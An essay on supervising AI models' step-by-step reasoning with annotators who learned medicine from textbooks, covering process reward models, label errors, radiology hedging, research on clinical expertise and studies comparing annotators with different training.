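# Supervising AI reasoning steps with annotators who learned a field from textbooks

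## Step labels, concept labels and secondhand expertise

Many AI models write out their reasoning in steps before they answer a hard question. Developers can train such a model by judging only its final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or by judging each step, which is called process supervision.

Outcome supervision is easy where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. But as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, checking only the answer doesn't show which step caused the success or failure. A model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning and get full credit for it.

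In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the best-known test of the alternative, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI paid people to read model-written solutions to hard mathematics problems. The annotators marked each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, for instance valid but a poor idea), and the supervision stopped at the first wrong step. These judgements are called step labels, and the team released about 800,000 of them as the dataset PRM800K.

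Step labels train a second model, the process reward model (PRM), which reads a problem and a partial solution and gives the latest step a score r between 0 and 1. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual training loss for one step:

loss = −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

Here y is 1 if the annotator marked the step sound and 0 if they marked it wrong. If the PRM cannot distinguish between the steps in a group, the score that minimises the loss for that group is the share of steps that annotators marked sound. So a PRM predicts the verdict its annotators would have given, which matches correctness only where the annotators were right.

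Developers can use the scores to rank solutions or to train the reasoning model. To rank solutions, they have a model write many, score them all with the PRM, and keep the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. With 100 candidate solutions per question, on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, their PRM picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the reasoning model learns to write steps that score well. Errors in the labels then affect what the model writes as well as which solutions developers keep.

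*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three sources of step labels: human annotation, sampled continuations and automated judging. In the sampling method, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, a model continues many times from a given step, and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known right answer. This requires a known right answer. Lightman and colleagues expected easily checked answers to become rarer in more complex domains, and a hospital record seldom includes one. Without a known answer, the label has to come from a person, or from an automatic judge that somebody has checked against a person.

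Human judgement can also enter through concept labels, which are judgements that a human-readable feature is present in an item, such as a bone spur in a knee X-ray or a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in a chest film. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained models that first predict such concepts and then compute the answer from those concepts alone. Concept labels often need more options than yes and no. The labelling scheme in *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, separates findings that a radiologist affirmed, denied or left uncertain from findings that never came up. Even radiologists used the scheme differently, with the more conservative ones leaning towards "uncertain" where the evidence pointed to a finding being present.

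### Who does the labelling

A practising expert does the work that produces the material, as a radiologist does for radiology reports or a tax lawyer for tax opinions. A secondhand annotator labels material from a field they have learned from textbooks, courses or guidelines but have not practised. Medical students are an obvious example, but the term depends on the material as much as on the person, so a heart surgeon with thirty years of practice is a secondhand annotator of pathology slides.

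Projects mostly use secondhand annotators because they can't get enough annotators with firsthand expertise. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects. Seven said that constraints such as cost and time kept them from regularly using human experts, whom they saw as the gold standard.

Money is only part of the problem. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* recruited fifteen clinicians over two years to label intensive care notes. Ten quit despite their interest, because of the training required before they could see the records and the labour of the task. The 300 notes were meant as a pilot, but annotating them took about 15 months and they became the dataset.

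Privacy narrows the pool of annotators further. *Natural language processing data services for healthcare providers* calls outsourced labelling unsuitable for clinical text, which contains identifiable patient data. A hospital project that can't post its records to a crowdsourcing site will look for annotators among people it can already reach. *An NLP Solution to Foster the Use of Information* (2022) anonymised its records but still recruited from the medical community, using physicians of different specialties and medical students.

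Readers can't tell from the word "expert" in a dataset's description whether anyone involved had worked in the field. *Web 2.0-Based Crowdsourcing for High-Quality Gold Standard Development*, for example, counts both clinicians and extensively trained laypeople as "expert annotators".

### Domain conventions, and an invented case

A good textbook covers the facts of a field but may not cover its domain conventions. These are the profession's shared habits about what words mean, what a writer may leave unsaid and what counts as enough evidence.

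Radiologists often hedge. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) worked with 1,473 annotated chest X-ray reports and found "cannot be excluded" among the five most common hedges. Of 439 mentions of pneumonia, 214 were tentative, 193 were firm denials and only 32 were outright statements that it was present. For pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), about 1% of mentions were tentative. Radiologists also skip parts of their reasoning. One may write "congestive heart failure" without mentioning the enlarged heart that usually goes with it, so a reader has to know whether the omission means the heart was not enlarged.

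Trainees seem to learn much of this on the job. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, writes that radiologists teach reporting skills largely informally and in the workplace. McCoubrie also distinguishes honest uncertainty from hedging, which radiologists sometimes use defensively. The two can be worded identically. Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, cite earlier work that found poor agreement between radiologists and non-radiologists on how much certainty phrases expressing uncertainty convey.

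In an invented case, a patient has an operation on Monday. On Tuesday she has no fever, and a radiologist writes of her chest X-ray: "Opacity at the left base. Pneumonia cannot be excluded." An AI model working through the record then produces the step "The opacity is probably atelectasis", meaning partial collapse of the lung.

Several findings support that step. Atelectasis is a common complication after all types of surgery, according to *Lung ultrasound in cardiac rehabilitation*, and *Automated identification of pneumonia in chest radiograph reports in critically ill patients* notes that radiologists frequently mention pneumonia and an alternative diagnosis in the same phrase. An opacity alone does not establish pneumonia, since the criteria in *Procalcitonin as a biomarker for postoperative pneumonia* also require a general sign, such as fever or an abnormal white-cell count, and at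 least two respiratory signs.

A practising expert might well mark the step as sound and the concept "pneumonia" as uncertain, because she reads the radiologist's hedge as a routine refusal to rule out a diagnosis on one film. A secondhand annotator has learned that pneumonia is a dangerous complication of surgery, so he reads the same words as a warning. He marks the step as wrong because it passes over a diagnosis the radiologist raised, and he labels pneumonia as present.

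If we score the annotators against the expert's labels, which makes those the reference labels, the secondhand annotator has raised a false alarm by marking a sound step as wrong. If the model had written "The patient has pneumonia" instead, the same misreading of the hedge would have led him to a miss, which is a wrong step passed as sound.

Real cases are less clear. Another radiologist might want to see the white-cell count before deciding and so mark the step neutral, or might know that the colleague who wrote the report hedges only when worried.

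One such label can affect more than its own step. If labelling stops at the first wrong step, a false alarm leaves every later step unlabelled. And because the solution's score is the product of its step scores, one low score can greatly reduce the total. With three other steps at 0.95 each and the atelectasis step at 0.9, the solution scores 0.77. If the PRM has learned to give that step 0.2, the solution scores 0.17 and ranks below any rival that scores between 0.17 and 0.77.

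### Agreement, and errors that people share

The standard check on labels is to give two people the same items and count how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them when one label is rare, since two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each flag 10% of steps as wrong and agree on 90% of all steps. If each had flagged steps at random at that rate, they would agree on 82% of steps, both flagging 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both passing 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Out of 100 steps, they both flag five and each flags five more that the other passes, so they agree on only a third of the steps that either flagged.

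Kappa depends heavily on what people are labelling. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected spoken chest X-ray interpretations from 501 radiologists and radiology trainees. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two readers, was 0.92 for pneumothorax and 0.30 for pneumonia. Since all of these readers were practising or training in radiology, a low kappa on "pneumonia" doesn't prove that the annotators lacked practice.

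A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct. Kappa measures consistency, and Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can agree with one another while systematically misinterpreting the concept. For example, two students taught from the same textbook may both flag the atelectasis step. If they flag the same ten steps out of 100, and all ten are sound, their kappa is 1 even though every flag is a false alarm.

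The chest X-ray data contain a milder version of the problem. Fully qualified radiologists agreed with each other more than any group of trainees did (0.79, against 0.68 for doctors in the second year after medical school). Yet their findings matched the original hospital report least often, 61.4% of the time, against 71.2% for fellows, who are doctors in advanced training. This probably has more to do with the reports than with the radiologists, since each report was one reader's interpretation. Reference labels are often just the best available, and a study that scores secondhand annotators against them inherits any errors in them.

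How much an error harms a model depends on whether it is random or systematic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as unpredictable variation across items that pushes the labels in no particular direction, and systematic error as a consistent, predictable departure from the intended concept. Under the loss function above, if annotators mislabel one step in ten at random, the PRM learns to give sound steps about 0.9 and wrong ones about 0.1, so sound steps still rank higher. If they all mistake one kind of sound step for a wrong one, the PRM learns to score that kind near 0, and more labels from the same people reinforce the error.

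*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) used simulation to show how annotators' errors affect a model trained on their labels. The study generated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human annotators, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. When the corruption was random, the network scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it had ignored much of the noise. When the simulated annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high because the test labels had the same bias. Where the true pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even at a kappa above 0.8, a level that many researchers took as a guarantee. The simulation used one input feature and one simple bias, so I would not apply its thresholds to radiology, but the mechanism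 does not depend on that setup. If the same secondhand annotators label both the training and test data, testing may not reveal the biases a model has learned from them.

Real annotators fall somewhere between these extremes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) modelled errors in a task where people judge how one sentence bears on another, and found that error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between labellers (0.30). Either a shared misreading or the difficulty of particular items would concentrate errors in this way.

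### What a comparison has to separate

The question is whether people who know a field only from study make systematic errors that practising experts do not, and whether models trained on their labels learn those errors. Comparing medical students with senior radiologists will not answer this on its own, because the groups differ in too many other ways.

The most obvious difference between the groups is years of training. The radiologists have had more teaching of every kind, including from textbooks, so a gap between the groups need not come from practice. The groups also differ in specialty. A physician in another specialty has years of practice but may still not know how radiologists hedge, so a study that groups all doctors together will make the effect harder to see.

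Experts can be at a disadvantage if they are new to the labelling task. A student who has labelled thousands of steps knows what the "neutral" label is for, while a consultant new to the guidelines may not. The guidelines can also favour either group. Harvey and colleagues class a label problem as ambiguity when the instructions do not settle the answer. An instruction that does not mention "cannot be excluded" may be ambiguous to a student but clear to a radiologist.

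Effort can also affect label quality. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees attributed many errors to fatigue or to shortcuts such as labelling by keyword, and a tired specialist labelling after a shift may do worse than a careful student. Time spent is a crude but useful measure of effort. In the chest X-ray study, the most junior doctors took a median of 5.2 minutes per interpretation and the fully qualified took 5.0, so haste probably doesn't explain the gap in agreement between them.

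## What practice adds to textbook knowledge: research on expertise

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how doctors become experts. Early researchers hoped to find that experienced physicians reason by a better method that medical schools could teach, but they found that students and physicians use much the same method. Both think of a few possible diagnoses early on and then look for evidence for or against them. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) reports that the experienced physicians' first hypotheses were better, and that later studies traced this to what the physicians knew and how they had organised it.

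How well a doctor diagnosed one case also did not predict how well they diagnosed another, even within one specialty. An annotation project's pneumonia test may therefore be a poor guide to how applicants will label heart failure.

### From causal chains to illness scripts

Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt proposed that medical knowledge develops in three stages, which Jaarsma, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) describe in *Expertise in clinical pathology*. In the first stage, students learn biomedical concepts and link them into chains of cause and effect. For example, a student explaining why the surgical patient with an opacity at the base of her lung might have atelectasis would reason that pain makes her take shallow breaths, which let small airways close. The blood then absorbs the air trapped beyond them, and that part of the lung collapses.

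In the second stage, students use these chains repeatedly in the clinic and begin to skip the concepts in the middle. Boshuizen and Schmidt call this knowledge encapsulation. "Atelectasis after surgery" becomes a single idea, and the student can go straight from the opacity to the diagnosis.

In the third stage, doctors come to rely on illness scripts, which are mental pictures of how diseases usually go. A script covers the enabling conditions (which patients get the disease, and in what circumstances), the fault (what goes wrong in the body) and the consequences (the signs and symptoms).

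*Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes a young woman who comes in clutching the left side of her head and says the pain started slowly. Her doctor thinks of migraine at once and expects throbbing pain and sensitivity to light. If she confirms both, the doctor may assume without asking that sleep relieves the headache, because the migraine script supplies that detail by default. An unexpected fever would bring to mind the script for a brain abscess instead.

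Radiologists can write "congestive heart failure" without mentioning the enlarged heart, perhaps because colleagues with the same script for the disease will assume it by default.

Lubarsky and colleagues argue that teachers cannot simply pass their scripts on to students, because each doctor's scripts develop from their own learning and patients. They add that some learners, often midway through training, have a great deal of knowledge but have not yet organised it into scripts. Many of the medical students who label clinical data probably fit that description.

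### Evidence for encapsulation

The best-known evidence comes from memory experiments. Chess experts remember more of a position from a game than weaker players do. But when researchers ask people to read a patient's case and write down what they remember, students partway through medical training often recall more than either beginners or experienced doctors. Psychologists call this the intermediate effect. Encapsulation would explain it. The students work through the case finding by finding and remember the findings, while the doctors absorb them into a few larger ideas and remember those.

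In *On the Origin of Intermediate Effects in Clinical Case Recall* (1993), Schmidt and Boshuizen investigated why students usually recall more of a clinical case than experts do by varying how long people could study it. The students recalled more than the experts when they had plenty of time, but their recall fell and the advantage disappeared when they had very little. The experts' recall hardly changed. This fits the idea that the students' extra recall comes from slow, deliberate processing that experts no longer need.

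Jaarsma and colleagues looked for encapsulation in explanations rather than memory. They gave seven slides of colon tissue to 13 pathologists with an average of 21 years' experience, 12 residents (doctors training in the specialty) and 13 second-year medical students. The participants diagnosed the slides on a digital microscope and then explained their diagnoses aloud. The pathologists described what they saw in terms of diagnoses and used short chains of reasoning, while the students described colours and shapes and used long chains. The residents based their diagnoses on specific abnormalities, took longer to reach them and checked more of the relevant areas.

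The theory predicts this result, but the measure is crude. The researchers measured the length of a chain by counting words such as "because" and "so", and an expert may use fewer of them because the diagnosis seems too obvious to need justifying. The pathologists were also, on average, thirty years older than the students, and had received five years of specialist teaching in addition to their practical experience.

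A larger recent study did not find that encapsulation increased. In *‘Tell me what you know’*, Valente, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked students in all six years at seven Brazilian medical schools to type everything they knew about two diseases, with five minutes for each. They analysed 447 answers on heart attacks and 429 on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. The median number of correct ideas rose from 8 in the first year to 18 in the fifth for heart attacks, and from 3 to 14 for COPD. Most of the gain came by the third year, when students start seeing patients.

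The researchers also counted encapsulated ideas, meaning terms such as "atherosclerosis" that can replace several sentences of explanation. They had expected the count to rise once students were working full-time on the wards. The median was zero in every year for COPD, while for heart attacks it was one in the third to fifth years and back to zero in the sixth.

This is weak evidence against the theory. Asking for "everything you know" encourages students to list details, and naming a disease without presenting a patient may not prompt them to recall knowledge they formed with patients. More advanced students also ran into the time limit, and no practising doctors took part for comparison. The most serious problem is that the two coders barely agreed on which ideas about heart attacks were encapsulated (0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). This is a concern for testing the theory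 on step labels, because a researcher would first have to identify which steps are compressed.

### Predictions for step labels

These experiments measured memory and explanation. Nobody in them labelled reasoning steps, so the theory's implications for step labels are predictions.

One risk is that annotators who learned the field from textbooks will wrongly flag steps where experts skip some of the reasoning. Suppose a model writes, "First day after surgery, no fever, opacity at the base, so atelectasis." A radiologist makes the same inference every week and accepts the step. An annotator who still needs the intermediate steps about shallow breathing and closed airways sees no argument for the conclusion and may mark the step as wrong.

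How often this happens would depend on how the model writes. Many reasoning models spell out far more than a clinician would, which leaves fewer gaps to object to. The problem should be worse for models trained on clinical notes or rewarded for brevity.

The theory also predicts that annotators will miss errors in steps that read like a textbook but do not fit the patient. Suppose the model writes, "Her white-cell count is slightly raised, which favours pneumonia over atelectasis." This is sound as a general rule because infection raises the count, but surgery often does too, so a slightly raised count the day after an operation is weak evidence. A good textbook mentions this, but the annotator still has to think of it unprompted while reading a sentence that sounds right.

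Practising experts should be better at noticing when a general rule doesn't fit a patient, because their illness scripts include the circumstances in which a disease occurs. Valente and colleagues cite earlier work by Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt in which experts made more use of these enabling conditions than novices did. If that carries over to labelling, textbook-trained annotators should miss errors most often in steps that apply a correct general rule to a patient it doesn't fit.

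Both kinds of error would be systematic, because students who learned the same causal chains would tend to object to the same gaps and accept the same plausible rules.

Encapsulation could also work against the experts. A pathologist who jumps from findings to diagnosis might skim a model's long explanation and overlook a mistake in the middle that a student fresh from a physiology course might catch. Experts can probably check such steps when they have to. Valente and colleagues cite a study by van de Wiel and colleagues in which even experienced participants unpacked their encapsulated knowledge when explaining clinical concepts. It is less clear whether a busy consultant would do this for hundreds of steps.

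A fairly cheap experiment could test the prediction about false alarms. Researchers would write a compressed and a spelled-out version of each solution, with the same medical content, and give each student and practising expert one version of every solution. If the theory is right, students should raise fewer false alarms on the spelled-out versions, while experts' labels should barely change.

### Script concordance tests

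Medical educators already have a test for the kind of judgement that scripts are supposed to support. A script concordance test presents a short case and a possible diagnosis or plan, adds one new fact, and asks how much that fact changes the picture. Candidates usually answer on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The test has no single official answer. Its makers put the same questions to a panel of practitioners, and the usual scoring rule gives partial credit:

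credit for an answer = panellists who chose it / panellists who chose the most popular answer

An item about the surgical patient might ask how a slightly raised white-cell count affects the likelihood of pneumonia. Suppose that nine of 15 panellists choose 0 because the operation alone could explain the count, while five choose +1 and one chooses +2. A student who answers 0 earns full credit, and one who answers +1 earns 5/9, or 0.56. A student who treats the count as strong evidence of infection and answers +2 earns only 1/9, or 0.11.

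In 2025 McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 such questions from ten datasets. An early version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully trained doctors, known as attending physicians. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) note in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that scores rose with clinical expertise. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

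The final version covered ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. All ten did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams. Models trained to reason at length had no consistent advantage, and o1-preview scored 58.2%, below the older style of model it was meant to improve on. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, so they often treated a new fact as decisive when the panel thought it changed little.

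These models were trained on far more medical text than any student reads, but they had never treated a patient. Their results therefore give some support to the view that reading alone leaves a gap, though the scoring method makes them harder to compare with doctors.

The test compares attending physicians with a panel of people much like themselves, so they earn credit for any habit they share with the panel, including a bad one. Valente and colleagues make the related point that the test measures agreement with experts and does not show how a candidate's scripts are organised.

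Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) showed in *Threats to Validity in the Use and Interpretation of Script Concordance Test Scores* that candidates can gain marks simply by avoiding the ends of the scale. Some of the models' deficit may therefore reflect a tendency to choose extreme answers rather than a lack of knowledge about the cases.

Defenders of the test reply that competent doctors differ on these questions, so an answer key with one correct option would be falsely precise. Such differences are expected under script theory, because each doctor has built scripts from different patients. Partial credit rewards a candidate for giving an answer within the range of professional opinion.

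For annotation, the strength of this reply depends on what the label is about. A panel is the natural way to find out what radiologists mean by "cannot be excluded", because their shared habit is the right answer. But the panel could be wrong about whether the patient had pneumonia, and her later test results would be a better reference for that. Replacing the panel with language models, as *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* tried for a 32-question test, would save money but remove the link to practice that makes the scores meaningful.

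The models in the 2025 benchmark are now old, and the newer evidence is mixed. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on a suite that includes the same 750 questions. Its overall ranking combines these questions with many other tests, so it is a poor guide to whether the gap with attending physicians has closed. Other benchmarks have adopted the format, including *ER-Reason* (2025), based on emergency department records.

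Jiang and colleagues also describe two 2026 studies that used different tests. Rao and colleagues gave 21 models 29 cases in stages. The models were strong on the final diagnosis but weak early on, when they settled on one explanation too soon. Newer models generally did better, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that announced the results. Brodeur and colleagues compared an advanced model with several hundred physicians, and it matched or beat them on text-based triage and reasoning under uncertainty.

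Brodeur and colleagues' result challenges the idea that good clinical judgement requires experience with patients. It is more relevant to annotation than to bedside care, because annotators also work from text. But a model learns from a vast body of writing, including a great deal by clinicians, and a student who has studied only textbooks has read a small fraction of that.

### Learning to judge from practitioners' talk

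Boshuizen and Schmidt trace expert judgement to repeated work with patients. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think people can acquire much of it by talking to practitioners. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work as an insider would. People gain interactional expertise through long immersion in practitioners' conversation, and Collins and Evans hold that it can support sound technical judgement in people who could never do the work. If they are right, an annotator might not need to have practised the field.

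Collins had earlier shown how much a field's publications can leave out. In the 1970s he studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded using published papers alone. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The papers lacked what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it fully into words.

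Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game. A judge questions a member of a group and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell from their answers which is which. Collins played the pretender himself after decades of studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. Jim Giles reported in *Sociologist Fools Physics Judges* (2006) that Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions from another specialist in the field. Nine researchers then read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell which came from the physicist, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

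The result is striking, but all nine were judging a single performance by one unusually committed outsider. Another set of games, in Collins, Evans and colleagues' *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006), gives the theory broader support. Colour-blind people were good at passing as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch were much worse at passing as people who have it. This difference fits the idea that exposure to talk is what counts, because colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, while few people spend much time listening to musicians discuss perfect pitch.

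Passing as an insider is still a different task from labelling, because a pretender can avoid subjects they know poorly, while an annotator has to judge whatever the model wrote. The hardest errors to catch are those that sound like something an insider would say.

Collins and Evans would not count textbook study as immersion. They class even reading research papers as a lower level of expertise, because readers can't tell from papers alone which claims specialists take seriously. Joseph Weber, for example, kept publishing claims to have detected gravitational waves long after most physicists had stopped believing them. An outsider who read only Weber's papers could easily have concluded that the waves had been found.

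Both theories imply that someone who has only read about a field will misjudge some of its material. They differ on people who have spent years around practitioners without doing their work. A clinical coder, who translates hospital records into standard codes, may have read thousands of radiology reports and often phoned radiologists with questions. Collins and Evans would expect that coder to read "cannot be excluded" much as a radiologist does. Boshuizen and Schmidt's account gives less reason to trust the coder's judgment of the step on the white-cell count, which requires noticing that a familiar rule does not fit this patient.

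Medical students are harder to classify because their clinical experience depends on their year of study. In the Brazilian schools that Valente and colleagues studied, first-year students were mostly learning basic science, while sixth-year students spent their days on the wards, seeing patients and listening to doctors discuss them. If a study describes its annotators only as "medical students", they could have been at either stage.

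## The same medical items labelled by people with different training

Hardly anyone has set out to compare people who have only studied a medical field with people who practise it. But several research groups have given the same sentences, reports or images to people with different backgrounds, usually to find out whom a labelling project could safely hire. Most of these comparisons are small, and none isolates the effect of practice.

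### How likely is "probably"?

The largest comparison concerns hedges, which caused the trouble in the invented case of the surgical patient. Scott, Barone and Koeling (2012), in *Corpus Annotation as a Scientific Task*, took 18 common hedges from medical records, including "may", "probably" and "consistent with", and chose six sentences for each. They recruited 122 people through medical schools and medical and biomedical newsgroups. Participants rated how likely the doctor who wrote each sentence thought the condition was, on an 11-point scale from 0% to 100%. The resulting 13,176 judgements cost £100 in total.

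Participants with medical training took the hedges to mean a higher likelihood than the others did. The difference was small but statistically significant (F(1,89) = 4.89, p < 0.05), meaning that a gap this large would appear less than one time in 20 if training made no difference. The paper does not report the gap in percentage points, but a rough calculation from its figures, assuming groups of similar size, gives about four points at most.

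Training had no significant effect on how consistent each person was. Among native English speakers, the standard deviation was about 8 points for one person's ratings of the same hedge and about 9 points for different people's average ratings of a hedge. A project that checked its annotators for consistency would have had no reason to prefer either group.

It would also have missed the shift. Suppose that a person's rating of a hedge has three parts:

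rating = h + g + e

Here h is what the hedge usually conveys, g is a shift shared by everyone with the same training, and e is the individual rater's own deviation. Two people from the same group who rate the same hedge share h and g, so their ratings differ only by the difference in e. Agreement within a group therefore depends on the spread of e, however large g is, and only a comparison between groups can reveal g.

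Near a cut-off, a small difference between groups can change the label. Suppose doctors rate "may" at 52% on average and other readers rate it at 48%, with a standard deviation of 9 points in each group. If a project labels a condition as present from 50% upwards, about 59% of the doctors would choose "present", compared with about 41% of the others, and large panels from the two groups would settle on opposite labels. "May" appeared in 108 of the 313 suitable sentences in the collection, so the word could change about a third of the labels.

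Scott and colleagues conclude that projects need medical experts to annotate medical language. Their data support a slightly weaker claim, because they compared people with and without medical training, which includes learning from textbooks. The trained group may have included both students and consultants.

Here the medically trained readers took hedges more seriously, which is the opposite of the invented case, where the secondhand annotator took "cannot be excluded" more seriously than the radiologist did. That phrase is not among the hedges named in the paper, and declining to rule something out may work differently from calling it probable. Still, we shouldn't assume we know which way inexperienced readers will err.

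Doctors who regularly read radiology reports may learn the convention without writing reports themselves. *Communication in radiology* (2022) asked radiologists and referring physicians at a cancer centre to rank phrases by certainty. "Suggestive of" averaged 7.8 among the radiologists and 7.59 among the referring physicians. Collins and Evans would expect something like this from people who have spent years talking with radiologists. Individual rankings varied widely, though, so two particular doctors could still misunderstand each other.

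In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (2026), a study of CT scans for suspected appendicitis, the original reports left 15.5% of cases indeterminate. Reviewers then reassessed the wording of the reports against fixed levels of certainty, without looking at the scans again, and the figure fell to 12.0%. More than a fifth of the indeterminate results had come from how the radiologists worded their reports.

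### A student, a physician and two radiographers

In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2023) compared how six annotators labelled the findings in 200 reports from a Copenhagen hospital. The annotators had 63 labels for findings that were present and 62 for findings the report ruled out. Three senior radiologists labelled the same reports, and a label entered the reference set if at least two of them had used it.

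The researchers scored each annotator with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of labels in both the annotator's set and the reference, TN the number in neither, FP the number only in the annotator's set, and FN the number only in the reference. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Because a report mentions only a few of the possible findings, TN is very large, and the MCC is close to the geometric mean of the share of the annotator's labels that are in the reference and the share of the reference labels that the annotator found. An annotator with 71% on both will score about 0.71.

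| Annotator | MCC, findings present | MCC, findings ruled out | Seconds per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 6 years' experience | 0.77 | 0.92 | 98 |
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 0.71 | 0.88 | 76 |
| Medical student, final year | 0.71 | 0.88 | 146 |
| Radiographer, 3 years' experience | 0.65 | 0.88 | 135 |
| Physician in another specialty, 7 years' experience | 0.64 | 0.77 | 99 |
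| Radiographer, 15 years' experience | 0.57 | 0.64 | 232 |

The student did as well as a radiologist with two years' experience and better than a physician with seven years' practice in another specialty. The radiographer with 15 years' experience as a radiological technician came last. In this sample, practice in another specialty helped less than a general medical education.

Li and colleagues suggest that experienced staff fall back on routine, so they work quickly and label only what matters in their own job. The labelling times fit this explanation for the physician, who spent a third less time on each report than the student, but not for the senior radiographer, who took longer than anyone. Unfamiliarity with the task or with the language of reports seems a more likely explanation for the radiographer.

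These results come from one person at each level of training, so a different student or physician could have reversed the order. The student was also within six months of graduating and had probably spent much time on the wards, so this was not a pure case of textbook learning.

The annotators over-used different labels. The student marked "diffuse infiltrate" (a widespread hazy area in the lungs) 22 times, while nobody else used it more than five times. The junior radiographer marked "decreased translucency", a broad term for lung that looks too white, 29 times, compared with at most ten for the others. Among findings that reports ruled out, the senior radiographer marked "consolidation" 23 times and the physician marked "cardiomediastinum", the broad category for the heart and the area around it, 21 times. The junior radiologist used "other non-pathological" 18 times, while nobody else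 used it more than twice. With only one person at each level, we can't tell whether a second student would also have over-used "diffuse infiltrate".

Majority voting removed many of these extra labels. In a more lenient count, which let a broad label match a narrower one of the same kind, each annotator had between 201 and 234 labels with no counterpart in the reference. Keeping only labels chosen by at least four of the six annotators left 122 such labels. But the vote also matched fewer reference labels than the student did, 702 compared with 741, because it discarded correct labels that only two or three people had spotted.

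When the researchers dropped the best annotator, the six-year radiologist, the vote matched more reference labels (723) but also produced more labels that matched none (162). Both increases probably came from the voting rule rather than the radiologist's absence, because with five people left, a label needed only three votes to be accepted.

The reference set was decided by a vote, which makes every individual look like an over-labeller. By the lenient count it contained 798 labels, while the six-year radiologist used 967. Some of the extra labels must be findings that one senior radiologist would also have marked but the other two did not. Scoring each senior radiologist separately would have shown how close to 1 anyone could realistically get.

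### Linking one fact to another

A label for a finding records what a report states, but labelling a reasoning step also requires judging whether one thing follows from another. *Building a semantically annotated corpus of clinical texts* (Roberts, Gaizauskas and colleagues, 2009) describes an older project that is closer to step labelling. Annotators marked conditions, drugs and tests in cancer patients' records from the CLEF corpus, then linked them. One note records that staff requested a full blood count and then that the patient was severely anaemic. To link the two, the annotator has to know that a blood count detects anaemia.

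The team asked three people who had not helped develop the guidelines to label five documents, and gave them very little training. Two clinicians who had helped develop the guidelines supplied the reference labels. The outside clinician agreed with the reference on 68% of the marked terms, a computational linguist on 73% and a biologist with some background in linguistics on 78%. The clinician also agreed least on links between terms, at 50%, compared with 55% for the biologist and 56% for the linguist.

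These totals don't show which kinds of links each annotator found, and that matters for step labels. When the team examined the disagreements, the clinician had identified more of the links that required medical knowledge, while the linguist had found more of the links that the wording made explicit and more cases where a pronoun referred back to an earlier term. If most items in a test need only careful reading, a careful outsider can score higher overall than a practising expert while missing the few items that need expertise.

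Five documents is a very small sample, and the reference labels favoured people who thought like the guidelines' developers. The team had decided that annotators should use medical knowledge to infer links, but found it hard to write specific rules for this.

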